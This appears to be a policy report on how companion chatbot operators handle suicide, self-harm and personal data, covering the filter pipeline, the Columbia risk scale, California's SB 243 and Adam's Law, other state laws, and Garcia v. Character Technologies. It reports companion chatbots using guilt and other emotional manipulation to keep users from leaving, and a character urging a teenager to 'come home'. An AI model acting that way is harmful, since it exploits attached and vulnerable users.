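# Safety policies of consumer companion chatbots on self-harm, dangerous content and personal data

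## What companion chatbots are and where safety rules act

A companion chatbot is an AI chatbot that a company designs, or that people use, to meet social or emotional needs over repeated conversations. It may play a friend, a partner or a character from a novel, and many products store some record of earlier conversations so the relationship can continue. The company that offers the chatbot to the public, called the operator, writes the safety rules, whether or not it built the underlying model. Among other things, these cover users at risk of suicide or self-harm, requests for dangerous instructions, and the disclosure of personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

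### The products and their users

Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters, the personalities that a chatbot plays, many of which users created. Chai has a similar public feed. Replika and Nomi offer something closer to a private friend. The user sets up a companion and adjusts its looks and backstory, and Nomi does not let users share their companions. Pi, which Inflection AI launched in 2023, has a single friendly personality for all users. The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude present them as tools for all sorts of tasks, but many people also use them for company.

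Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to the chief executive's sworn court declaration, reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives earlier figures of 20 million users and 80 minutes a day, from a previous chief executive. The change may mean that casual visitors have left. The company also barred under-18s from open-ended chat from late 2025, but it is unclear whether the newer figures come from before or after that change. State attorneys general cited 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). The operator told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed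 for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a winning bidder, under which the platform is to keep running. Replika has about 2 million monthly users, as estimated in Sacra's investment-research profile *Character.AI*.

The best recent figures on children's use come from *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. In 2026 eSafety surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Of these, 79% had used an AI companion or assistant, and 8% had used a companion, mostly Character.AI (5%). But 54% of the children who had used either kind had used it for what eSafety classes as companion-type purposes, a loose category that includes advice about physical health, and 22% had chatted about feelings or difficulties in their lives.

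Estimates of AI companion use vary widely across American and British surveys, probably in large part because respondents differ in what they count as a companion. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, collects several of these surveys. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots and 9% use Character.AI, while Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. In a UK survey, 79% of teenage respondents had used one, and ChatGPT was the "companion" they most often preferred. Among people who told the UK's AI Security Institute that they use AI for emotional support, only 5% used a product marketed for companionship.

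### One message through the system

Suppose a user has spent an hour in a story about a knight and a castle and then types, "I don't want to be here any more." The user may want to leave the castle or may no longer want to be alive. Several pieces of software run between that message and the reply, and an operator can set a rule at each.

The first is the input filter, which checks what the user writes. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of terms. A better kind uses a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "suicide risk" or "no risk". The operator can take drastic action at this point because the message has not reached the model yet. It can block the message, route it to a different model, or attach a crisis referral, which is a message that directs the user to a crisis line or other human help. No rule at this point can settle what the user meant. The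 knight message contains no term that an ordinary list would catch, and a classifier that runs on one message at a time does not see the castle mentioned elsewhere in the conversation. Some products have no input filter, and the four companies that eSafety questioned in October 2025 differed widely in how many of their models had one.

Next, the software assembles the text from which the model will work. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains hidden instructions on how to behave in the product, along with the character's description. Rules here are quick and easy to change. Nomi, for instance, told eSafety that it had added a permanent hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. But a system prompt is only more text, and other text can conflict with it. If the character's description calls for a knight who never leaves the story, it conflicts with an instruction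 to step out of role when a user seems at risk, and nobody can guarantee which one the model will follow.

Stored memory goes in at the same moment, as notes or extracts from earlier conversations. A rule can set what the product keeps, for how long, and whether a disclosure from last month should affect tonight's reply. That could matter a good deal for the knight message. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that past suicide attempts and past self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. No rule can supply a history that the user never shared. The primer also warns that memory can prop up delusions across conversations and deepen dependence on the chatbot.

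The model then generates a reply. Rules act here through training, especially fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Training can cover situations that no list anticipated, and a well-trained model might have the knight pause and ask what the user means. But a developer cannot inspect a trained model to confirm that it contains a rule, and the same message can produce different replies. Many operators also start from somebody else's model and may not know what went into its original training. Only about a third of Character.AI's models were its own in September 2025, by eSafety's count, and Chub AI, a smaller companion service, used only models that members of an open community had fine-tuned.

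The output filter runs after the model and checks the chatbot's reply before it is sent. It works regardless of how the bad text arose, so it is a useful backstop when an earlier stage has failed. However, it misses what a reply leaves out. If a user talks about being alive and the chatbot, playing a knight, offers to saddle the horses, the filter finds nothing to block even though the reply ignores what the user said.

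Last, the product displays the reply along with anything the operator adds around it, such as a banner with a crisis line, a warning, or a notice about time spent. Ordinary code produces the banner without the model, so this is the only stage where a rule can guarantee exact wording, although it can't ensure that the user calls the crisis line.

### The documents that make up a policy

An operator rarely has one document that contains all these rules. The terms of service are a contract with the user. They give the operator grounds to remove a character or close an account, and they have no effect on the words that a model generates. Gaps in them still matter. When eSafety sent its notices, Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit using the service for instruction in self-harm or suicide, and Chub AI's did not prohibit encouraging either. The regulator also asked how many user reports each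 company had confirmed as breaches of its terms over three months. Character.AI had 642 about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI had no such term, so it had nothing to count a breach against. (These numbers say little about how much harm occurred, since they depend on the size of the service and on how easily users can report.)

Community guidelines usually restate the same prohibitions in plainer language and add rules for the characters that users create and publish. The guidelines take effect before a conversation starts, by keeping characters that violate them out of the catalogue.

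Besides their public pages, companies have internal instructions, such as guidance for the people who label training examples, manuals for the moderators who decide on reports, and settings for the filters. These have the most direct effect on what a user reads, but outsiders seldom see them. OpenAI is a partial exception because it publishes its Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave. Companies also need staff to carry out the instructions. Character.AI told eSafety that 37 people worked on trust and safety, 16 of them moderators. Chai reported 6.5. Chub AI had nobody dedicated to it, and neither did Nomi, which had seven employees in total.

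The protocol is the operator's written procedure for preventing self-harm content and responding to users at risk. California's SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their protocols. The protocol has to cover all the stages above, because a referral triggered by the input filter is of little use if the character then continues the story as though nothing had happened.

### Levels of suicide risk

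A protocol that treats every remark about distress or self-harm alike will send the same crisis number to someone who has had a miserable day and to someone with a suicide plan. Clinicians distinguish non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, from suicidal ideation, which is thinking about suicide. Ideation is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves. Clinicians also separate ideation from intent and planning. Intent means the person intends, to some degree, to act on those thoughts, and a plan means they have begun to work out the details.

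The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale ranks levels of suicidal ideation by severity. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* describes it as a series of plain questions that anyone can ask without mental health training. The definitions below follow the short screening version, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008).

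| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, intent or plan |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, without a specific plan or intent to act |
| 4 | Some intent to act, without a specific plan |
| 5 | A plan worked out at least in part, with some intent to carry it out |

Level 1 is passive ideation, and levels 2 to 5 are active. The interviewer asks everyone about levels 1 and 2, and asks about levels 3 to 5 only if the person answers yes at level 2. Finally, the interviewer asks everyone whether they have done or prepared anything to end their life, so a person who denies having suicidal thoughts can still report preparations.

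These levels do not include self-injury without suicidal intent. The systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* explains that the full Columbia scale has separate sections for the severity of ideation, its intensity, behaviour, and the lethality of any attempt, and that non-suicidal self-injury belongs under behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz instead put it at the start of a single spectrum that runs up to an attempt. The Columbia arrangement seems safer for a protocol. A user who self-injures may have no wish to die, in which case a reply about suicide misses the point. But past self-injury is also a strong warning sign for later attempts, and a protocol that classes it as the mildest level of suicidality would lose that information.

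The upper levels have some predictive value. In one study, among adolescents who had already attempted suicide, those who reported intent at the start, with or without a plan, had higher odds of another attempt during the study. But predicting what one person will do is still very hard. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move between levels, sometimes within one conversation.

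The scale is also harder to apply to chatbot conversations because it relies on asking questions, whereas a classifier has only what the user happened to write. A user who doesn't mention a plan may still have one. The knight message would reach level 1 at most, and the next step on the scale is a direct question.

### Why companions are harder to govern than assistants

JCOTS argues that the line between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from language models and design features that both share. The usage figures support this view on the question of which products rules should cover. But the same report cites a 2025 test in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis on 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. The assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companions 22.2% of the time. All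 the assistants had an explicit content policy on self-harm, compared with fewer than half of the companions. Products have changed since, so the exact percentages may no longer hold, but a gap that large suggests that the same rule can be much harder to make work in a companion.

Safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on, which OpenAI has acknowledged for its own models, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. Companion chatbots can come close to the worst case for this failure, because a user may spend two hours a day with the same character, with memory carried over between conversations. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe may be finished in two minutes.

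When users are attached to a chatbot, the bluntest safety measures can harm them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that cutting off a conversation may do harm by abandoning someone in a crisis. Even routine changes carry some risk. JCOTS describes users who felt grief and distress when an update altered a companion's personality. Users may also experience a sudden tightening of safety rules as a change in someone they know.

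Fiction makes it harder to tell whether a user is in distress, because stories are full of despair and death. A filter that treats all of it as a warning will disrupt legitimate storytelling and teach users to ignore referrals. Chai told eSafety that it deliberately avoids sentiment analysis, which sorts text by emotional tone, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", and tries to classify the user's intent instead. That objection is fair, but a reader cannot tell the user's intent from the knight message, and some people find it easier to talk about their own distress through a character.

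On services with user-made characters, users also write part of the model's instructions. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found characters built around self-harm, bullying and coercion. An operator can screen characters when they are published, but a character with a harmless description can still lead to a harmful conversation. Removal can also be partial. When Chai's classifiers flagged a character as unsuitable for children, the company removed it from the public feed and default search.

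Operators earn more when people keep talking. Rijo reports that advertising brought Character.AI about $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of that month's revenue, and advertising income depends on time spent in the app. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbye exchanges on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 37.4% of them, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the chatbot's response used some form of emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt, and a follow-up study found that such tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A model trained towards longer conversations could learn these tactics without anyone intending it. Even so, a rule that a companion must let a tired or distressed user go shortens the conversations that operators earn money from.

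## Deciding which products, users and laws the policy covers

Before writing a protocol, an operator has to work out whether its product legally counts as a companion chatbot and which users must get extra protection. In the United States, this depends mostly on state law. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, while Congress was still considering a bill. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is worth reading closely because it is short and California's newer law on children reuses its definition.

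### SB 243 clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Under the bill, the ways of meeting those needs include having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of the operator's intentions or advertising.

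The definition excludes three kinds of product. The first is a bot used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. The second is a video game character that can discuss only the game. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses.

The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot "platform" available to a user in California, including companies based elsewhere. In its legislative analysis *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interprets "platform" narrowly, as a service that offers multiple chatbots. A product with a single personality might then be exempt, but relying on this would be risky, and Inflection AI publishes a protocol for Pi, which has only one personality.

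The statute's central duty is that an operator must stop its chatbots from engaging with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm. The statute leaves nearly everything else to the operator. It does not define what counts as expressing suicidal ideation or set a standard for how often the protocol must work. It also does not address instructions for violence or the disclosure of phone numbers and home addresses, so an operator could comply without a rule on either.

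The operator must publish "details on the protocol" on its website, though the statute does not specify how much detail. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and tell them that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human.

Further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never asks about age will seldom know that a user is a minor, so these duties will seldom apply to it. The duties are also about to end, as explained below.

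From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols, without identifying users. Since a report in 2027 would cover 2026, operators should have been counting since January 2026. The count will be hard to interpret because a high number could come from a large service, a distressed user base or an oversensitive classifier, and because it omits every case the system missed.

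The same section requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define the phrase. The requirement is easy to overlook because it comes at the end of the clauses on reporting. The next section of this report discusses whether any method of detecting risk in chat counts as evidence-based.

A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation. If each conversation without a valid protocol counted as one, the sums could grow quickly, but a claimant would still have to show that the violation injured them.

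### A romance app, a general assistant and a game character

A romance app is clearly covered. It exists to meet a social need, and the user returns every evening to the same partner, who remembers the day before. None of the exclusions applies. Limiting the app to adults doesn't remove the central duty, because the protocol has to cover users of every age.

The definition probably covers the major general assistants, though they are harder to classify. The committee's analysis states that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, since many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. The productivity exclusion covers only bots with no other use, and people who ask an assistant for help with a spreadsheet may also ask it about a break-up. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) also expect the definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots,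 provided that they can recall a user's past interactions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* suggests that even a bank's motivational money coach or a school's "study buddy" could qualify. The statute does not settle whether an assistant with its memory switched off qualifies.

The exclusion applies to a game character, such as a blacksmith who sells swords, if its lines come from a script about swords. If a language model writes the lines, the exclusion applies only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. Instructing the model to stay on topic may not be enough, since a system prompt cannot guarantee what a model will do. A character outside the exclusion is a companion chatbot only if it can also meet social needs and sustain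 a relationship. A character that remembers the player and will talk about their day can probably do both.

A studio that designs its blacksmith character to respond kindly to a suicidal player has arguably enabled it to discuss self-harm, which weakens the studio's claim to the exclusion. The safer course is to have ordinary code display the crisis referral outside the character's dialogue, and to write a protocol anyway.

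### Adam's Law and children in California

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

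The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but drops the word "platform" from its definition of an operator, which therefore clearly covers a service with one chatbot. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publish how it does so.

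An operator that admits children takes on much more from 1 July 2027. It must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and publish a child safety policy. Some default settings can be changed only by a parent: no memory carried over between conversations, no push notifications, a limit of one hour per session and a limit of two hours a day. (The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has suitable safeguards.)

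The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging a child towards self-harm, drugs, disordered eating or harming other people. The measures must also address simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Emotional support is a central purpose of many companions, so this last restriction may persuade some operators to turn children away altogether.

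When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, the law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It can do both. News coverage has overstated this requirement. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A separate clause does require an operator to notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

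The section of Adam's Law that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed start, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them don't begin until 1 July. As the text reads, neither statute will require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors in between. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout and other laws still apply, so an operator would be unwise to switch off its existing safeguards during those months.

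Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over most of the duties that protect child users. Independent audits start by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most dedicated companion companies fall below that threshold. Character.AI, one of the largest, took in only about $5 million in August 2026. Until 2032, the audits will therefore mainly cover large technology companies, even though smaller services have some of the thinnest safety staffing.

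### The other states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared all twelve state laws shortly before Newsom signed Adam's Law. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol that detects suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to help. The table shows where the laws differ.

| Provision | States |
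|---|---|
| In force by September 2026 | New York, California, Hawaii |
| Taking effect in 2027 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Broad definition: any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |
| No added duties for minors | New York, Rhode Island |
| Escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
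| Clinical or evidence-based standard | Oregon, Hawaii, California |

California is in the last row because SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues count the same requirement in Hawaii's law as an indirect reference to clinical practice, but they name only Hawaii's and Oregon's laws as referring to clinical practice even indirectly.

Oregon's standard is more demanding than California's. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources, Oregon requires the operator to provide further intervention designed using "clinical best practices and expertise". California's SB 243 has no equivalent requirement, so an operator that only repeats the same crisis banner might satisfy its referral rule but not Oregon's.

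Several of the laws also extend the protocol beyond suicide and self-harm to severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. An operator with users in every state will probably find it simplest to write one protocol that covers all of these, since otherwise it would have to work out where each distressed user lives before deciding how to respond.

Connecticut has taken the most restrictive approach to children. It forbids an operator from offering them a companion chatbot if the operator could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, in October 2025, hours after signing another chatbot law, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The word "capable" makes such a rule difficult to apply, since almost any language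 model can produce almost anything under some conditions. The rule's reach will depend largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its detailed rules were still unfinished in late October 2026. The governor signed the act on 29 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists its main duties: operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and create protocols on suicide and self-harm. They must also report each year to the attorney general, who can demand any measurements needed to judge whether the safeguards work. Such measurements are a better test than California's count of referrals, at least if the attorney general chooses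 them well.

The attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August, released a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Under one of the August proposals, described in MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the notice telling minors that they are talking to an AI would stay on screen throughout the conversation. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules. Businesses wanted more time, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that such a promise does not bind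 future decisions. The complaint is reasonable, since the final rules were due only shortly before the start date. But the act itself requires operators to have a protocol, so they can begin writing one before the rules are final.

### Federal action and other countries

The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban minors from using AI companions. Every user would need an account, and operators would have to verify that the user is an adult without relying on the user's word. The bill moved to the Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026 and was still there when Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* described it. The article supports liability for chatbots that push minors towards self-harm, but argues that the bill's definition of a companion needs revision. The House version keeps the Senate bill's original, broader language,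 so supporters of a ban have not yet agreed on which products it would cover.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into several AI companies, Newsday reported the following month. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, and asked the companies about the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. Such a study imposes no rules on operators, though the answers can lead to enforcement later.

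Australia relies on codes that the technology industry drafts and the regulator, eSafety, registers. The codes registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026, and they require companion chatbots to keep sexual material and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children. The codes restrict what children can reach, whereas California's SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure.

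Parliament wrote the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly with social media and search engines in mind. The regulator, Ofcom, confirmed in 2024 that the act applies to services where users share the characters they make, which would include Character.AI. The act is harder to apply to private companions that neither search the web nor let users share anything, and ministers have promised to close this gap. Nomi is closer to these private companions because its users cannot share the ones they make.

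China has the most interventionist approach. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, and the operator to contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. A human takeover addresses the weakness of an automated referral, which the user can ignore. But it requires trained staff at all hours, which a company with seven employees could not provide, and it means that someone reads very private conversations.

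### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts as well as legislatures have shaped operators' policies. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become intensely dependent on a character that engaged him in romantic and sexual conversations, and that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards or warnings. According to the committee's analysis of AB 1988, the character's last messages reportedly urged him to "come home" to it as soon as possible. Like the knight message, the phrase looks harmless out of context.

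The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google, and dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Two parts of the ruling matter for other operators. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the claims. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, overstates the ruling when it says the judge rejected the idea of free speech rights for chatbots. She left the question open,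 and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

Conway also allowed the product liability claims, which can hold a maker responsible for a defective product. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app, while a character's opinions would count as ideas or expressions. A chatbot that stays in character when a user mentions suicide is harder to classify, because its replies are words but they also result from its design.

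The family settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gave operators a practical reason to consider their safeguards as well as what their chatbots say, because a claimant may find it easier to challenge a missing safeguard than a particular sentence.

### Age limits and age checks

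In October 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day. They could still use some other features, such as making stories and videos with characters. The company said it would enforce the ban by estimating ages with its own model and using an outside verification service.

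A ban like this works only as well as its age check. Asking for a date of birth is the weakest check. The state attorneys general's count of under-18s on Character.AI includes only users who declared such an age, so it misses an unknown number of minors who entered an earlier year of birth. Under SB 243 as it stands in 2026, an operator with no other information about such a user does not "know" that the user is a minor, so it owes them none of the extra duties.

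This gives operators a reason not to find out whether a user is a minor. Critics made the same point about a group of state bills covered in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and the duties in Arizona's applied only to minors who held an account. One critic called such wording a "technical loophole", since a company may have good reason to think that a user is a child without having been told. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also disliked the provisions, but for different reasons.

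Adam's Law removes much of that incentive by making operators either find out users' ages or protect everyone. In an app, the age check will mostly rely on a signal from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass on an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A companion opened in a web browser may receive no such signal, in which case operators must follow the standard that the state's attorney general is writing for social media. Eichen and Leong explain that the proposed version permits facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It expressly rejects self-declared age.

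A browser user's own statement of age is not enough, yet the phone's signal may also rest on an age that somebody typed in at set-up. If a parent entered it, the signal is probably much more reliable than a date of birth given by a teenager who wants access, but it may be no better if the teenager entered it or borrows a parent's phone.

Stronger age checks also have drawbacks. Facial estimation is least reliable for people close to 18, where the decision matters most. Identity documents are more reliable, but many adults will hesitate to link their legal name to intimate conversations, and the operator will have another set of sensitive records to protect. An operator could avoid checks by giving all users the protections for children, but it would then have to keep memory off and the two-hour limit on for anyone it didn't know to be an adult. A homework helper could still work under those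 restrictions, but a companion app would lose most of what it sells if it forgot its users every night.

Others would put more weight on parents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can easily find and understand. These tools help families that use them, but they do little for teenagers whose parents don't know they have an account, and those teenagers may be the ones at most risk.

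Even with age checks, the protocol needs to work for children. Some minors will pass as adults under any check, and a teenager shut out of one service may move to another.

### The dispute over general assistants

Operators of general assistants have argued that companion rules should not apply to them. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, told Colorado that its act mainly concerns companion-style services marketed to consumers, and asked the state to exclude general-purpose productivity tools. The version the Colorado General Assembly was considering in April 2026 covered systems open to the public that "primarily" simulate human conversation, and it is unclear whether a general assistant fits that description. In California, a cable and broadband trade group opposed AB 1988 for using SB 243's definition, and recommended New York's narrower one.

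A narrower definition could change which products the policy covers. The definition in the vetoed AB 1064, which Washington State's technology agency reproduces (WaTech, 2025), covered only systems that retained information from earlier sessions, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A romance app typically does all three, but an assistant that remembers its users and discusses their divorces would not be covered if it waited for them to bring up their feelings.

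The industry has a reasonable argument that some duties make little sense for a tool people mostly use to write code or check their homework. A two-hour daily limit, for example, could cut off a student in the middle of an essay. The assistants also did far better than the companions in the 2025 test with simulated adolescents in crisis that JCOTS cites, so a legislature might reasonably start with the companions.

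The case against exempting general assistants is that people also use them for emotional support. In the UK, most people who turned to AI for this used something other than a dedicated companion. The committee's analysis of AB 1988 lists 18 cases in which people have alleged that a chatbot contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. Thirteen involve ChatGPT or Gemini, and five involve Character.AI, Chai or Nomi. Because these are allegations and the general assistants have many more users, the list cannot show which kind of product is more dangerous per user. But an exemption would put most of these cases outside the law. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

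Much of the disagreement comes from treating the rules as a single package. The argument for exempting assistants from a suicide protocol is weak, because users disclose suicidal thoughts to them, and a crisis referral is easy to provide and does not interfere with ordinary work. A legislature could apply limits on session length, simulated romance and emotional reliance only to products with the features that create the risk, such as a persistent persona or messages that prompt the user to return. A coding assistant would then face few requirements beyond the suicide protocol. If its maker added a flirtatious character that remembered past conversations, the other rules would apply too, whatever the company called the product.

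## Detecting self-harm and suicide risk in conversations

An operator must notice that a user is at risk before it can refer them to human help. Before choosing software, it has to decide how serious a remark must be to count, whether to look for risk in the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, and how much of the conversation to read at once.

### Which levels of risk trigger an alert

SB 243's referral duty covers suicidal ideation, which includes a passive wish to be dead, so an operator that refers users only after they mention a plan is probably acting too late.

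Some operators' detection systems respond to a wider range of conversations than the law requires. Anthropic's published protocol for Claude describes automated systems that also respond when a user asks how to help someone else in distress or works on fiction with strong themes of suicide. The only automatic consequence is a banner with crisis services, so a novelist who sees it by mistake loses very little. This approach would suit a companion app less well because so much role-play is dark.

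An operator needs grades of risk as well as a threshold to match its response to the seriousness of the risk. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, use four levels based on the Columbia scale. The lowest covers text that mentions suicide without any sign that the writer is at risk, and requires only that resources be available. Passive ideation calls for direct engagement and a safety plan. Active thoughts with signs of preparation call for a prompt evaluation, and a recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. Krishnan and colleagues argue that without grades, an operator must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or respond too weakly to the most serious ones.

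Saltz and Leibowicz describe a debate among clinicians over whether to assign risk levels at all, since a person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and a person labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress. I don't think this is a case against grading, but it suggests that a chatbot should still respond, though more softly, when it grades the risk as low.

In practice, a chatbot may also apply a different threshold from the one in the protocol. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the crisis banner in OpenAI's service for health questions appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, and less reliably in the more severe ones. In an earlier case, the researchers tested the same suicidal thoughts with and without normal medical findings. A crisis message appeared in all 16 responses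 without the findings and in none of the 16 with them.

### Inputs, outputs or both

Most evidence of a user's state is in what the user writes, so most detection relies on input checks. Output checks mainly stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but they can also help detect risk, because the chatbot's reply may reflect a meaning in the conversation that the input filter missed.

Character.AI told eSafety that, in 2025, it checked all users' messages against a list of terms, and a match could trigger a referral. In the version for under-18s, a classifier that checked the chatbot's replies could also trigger one.

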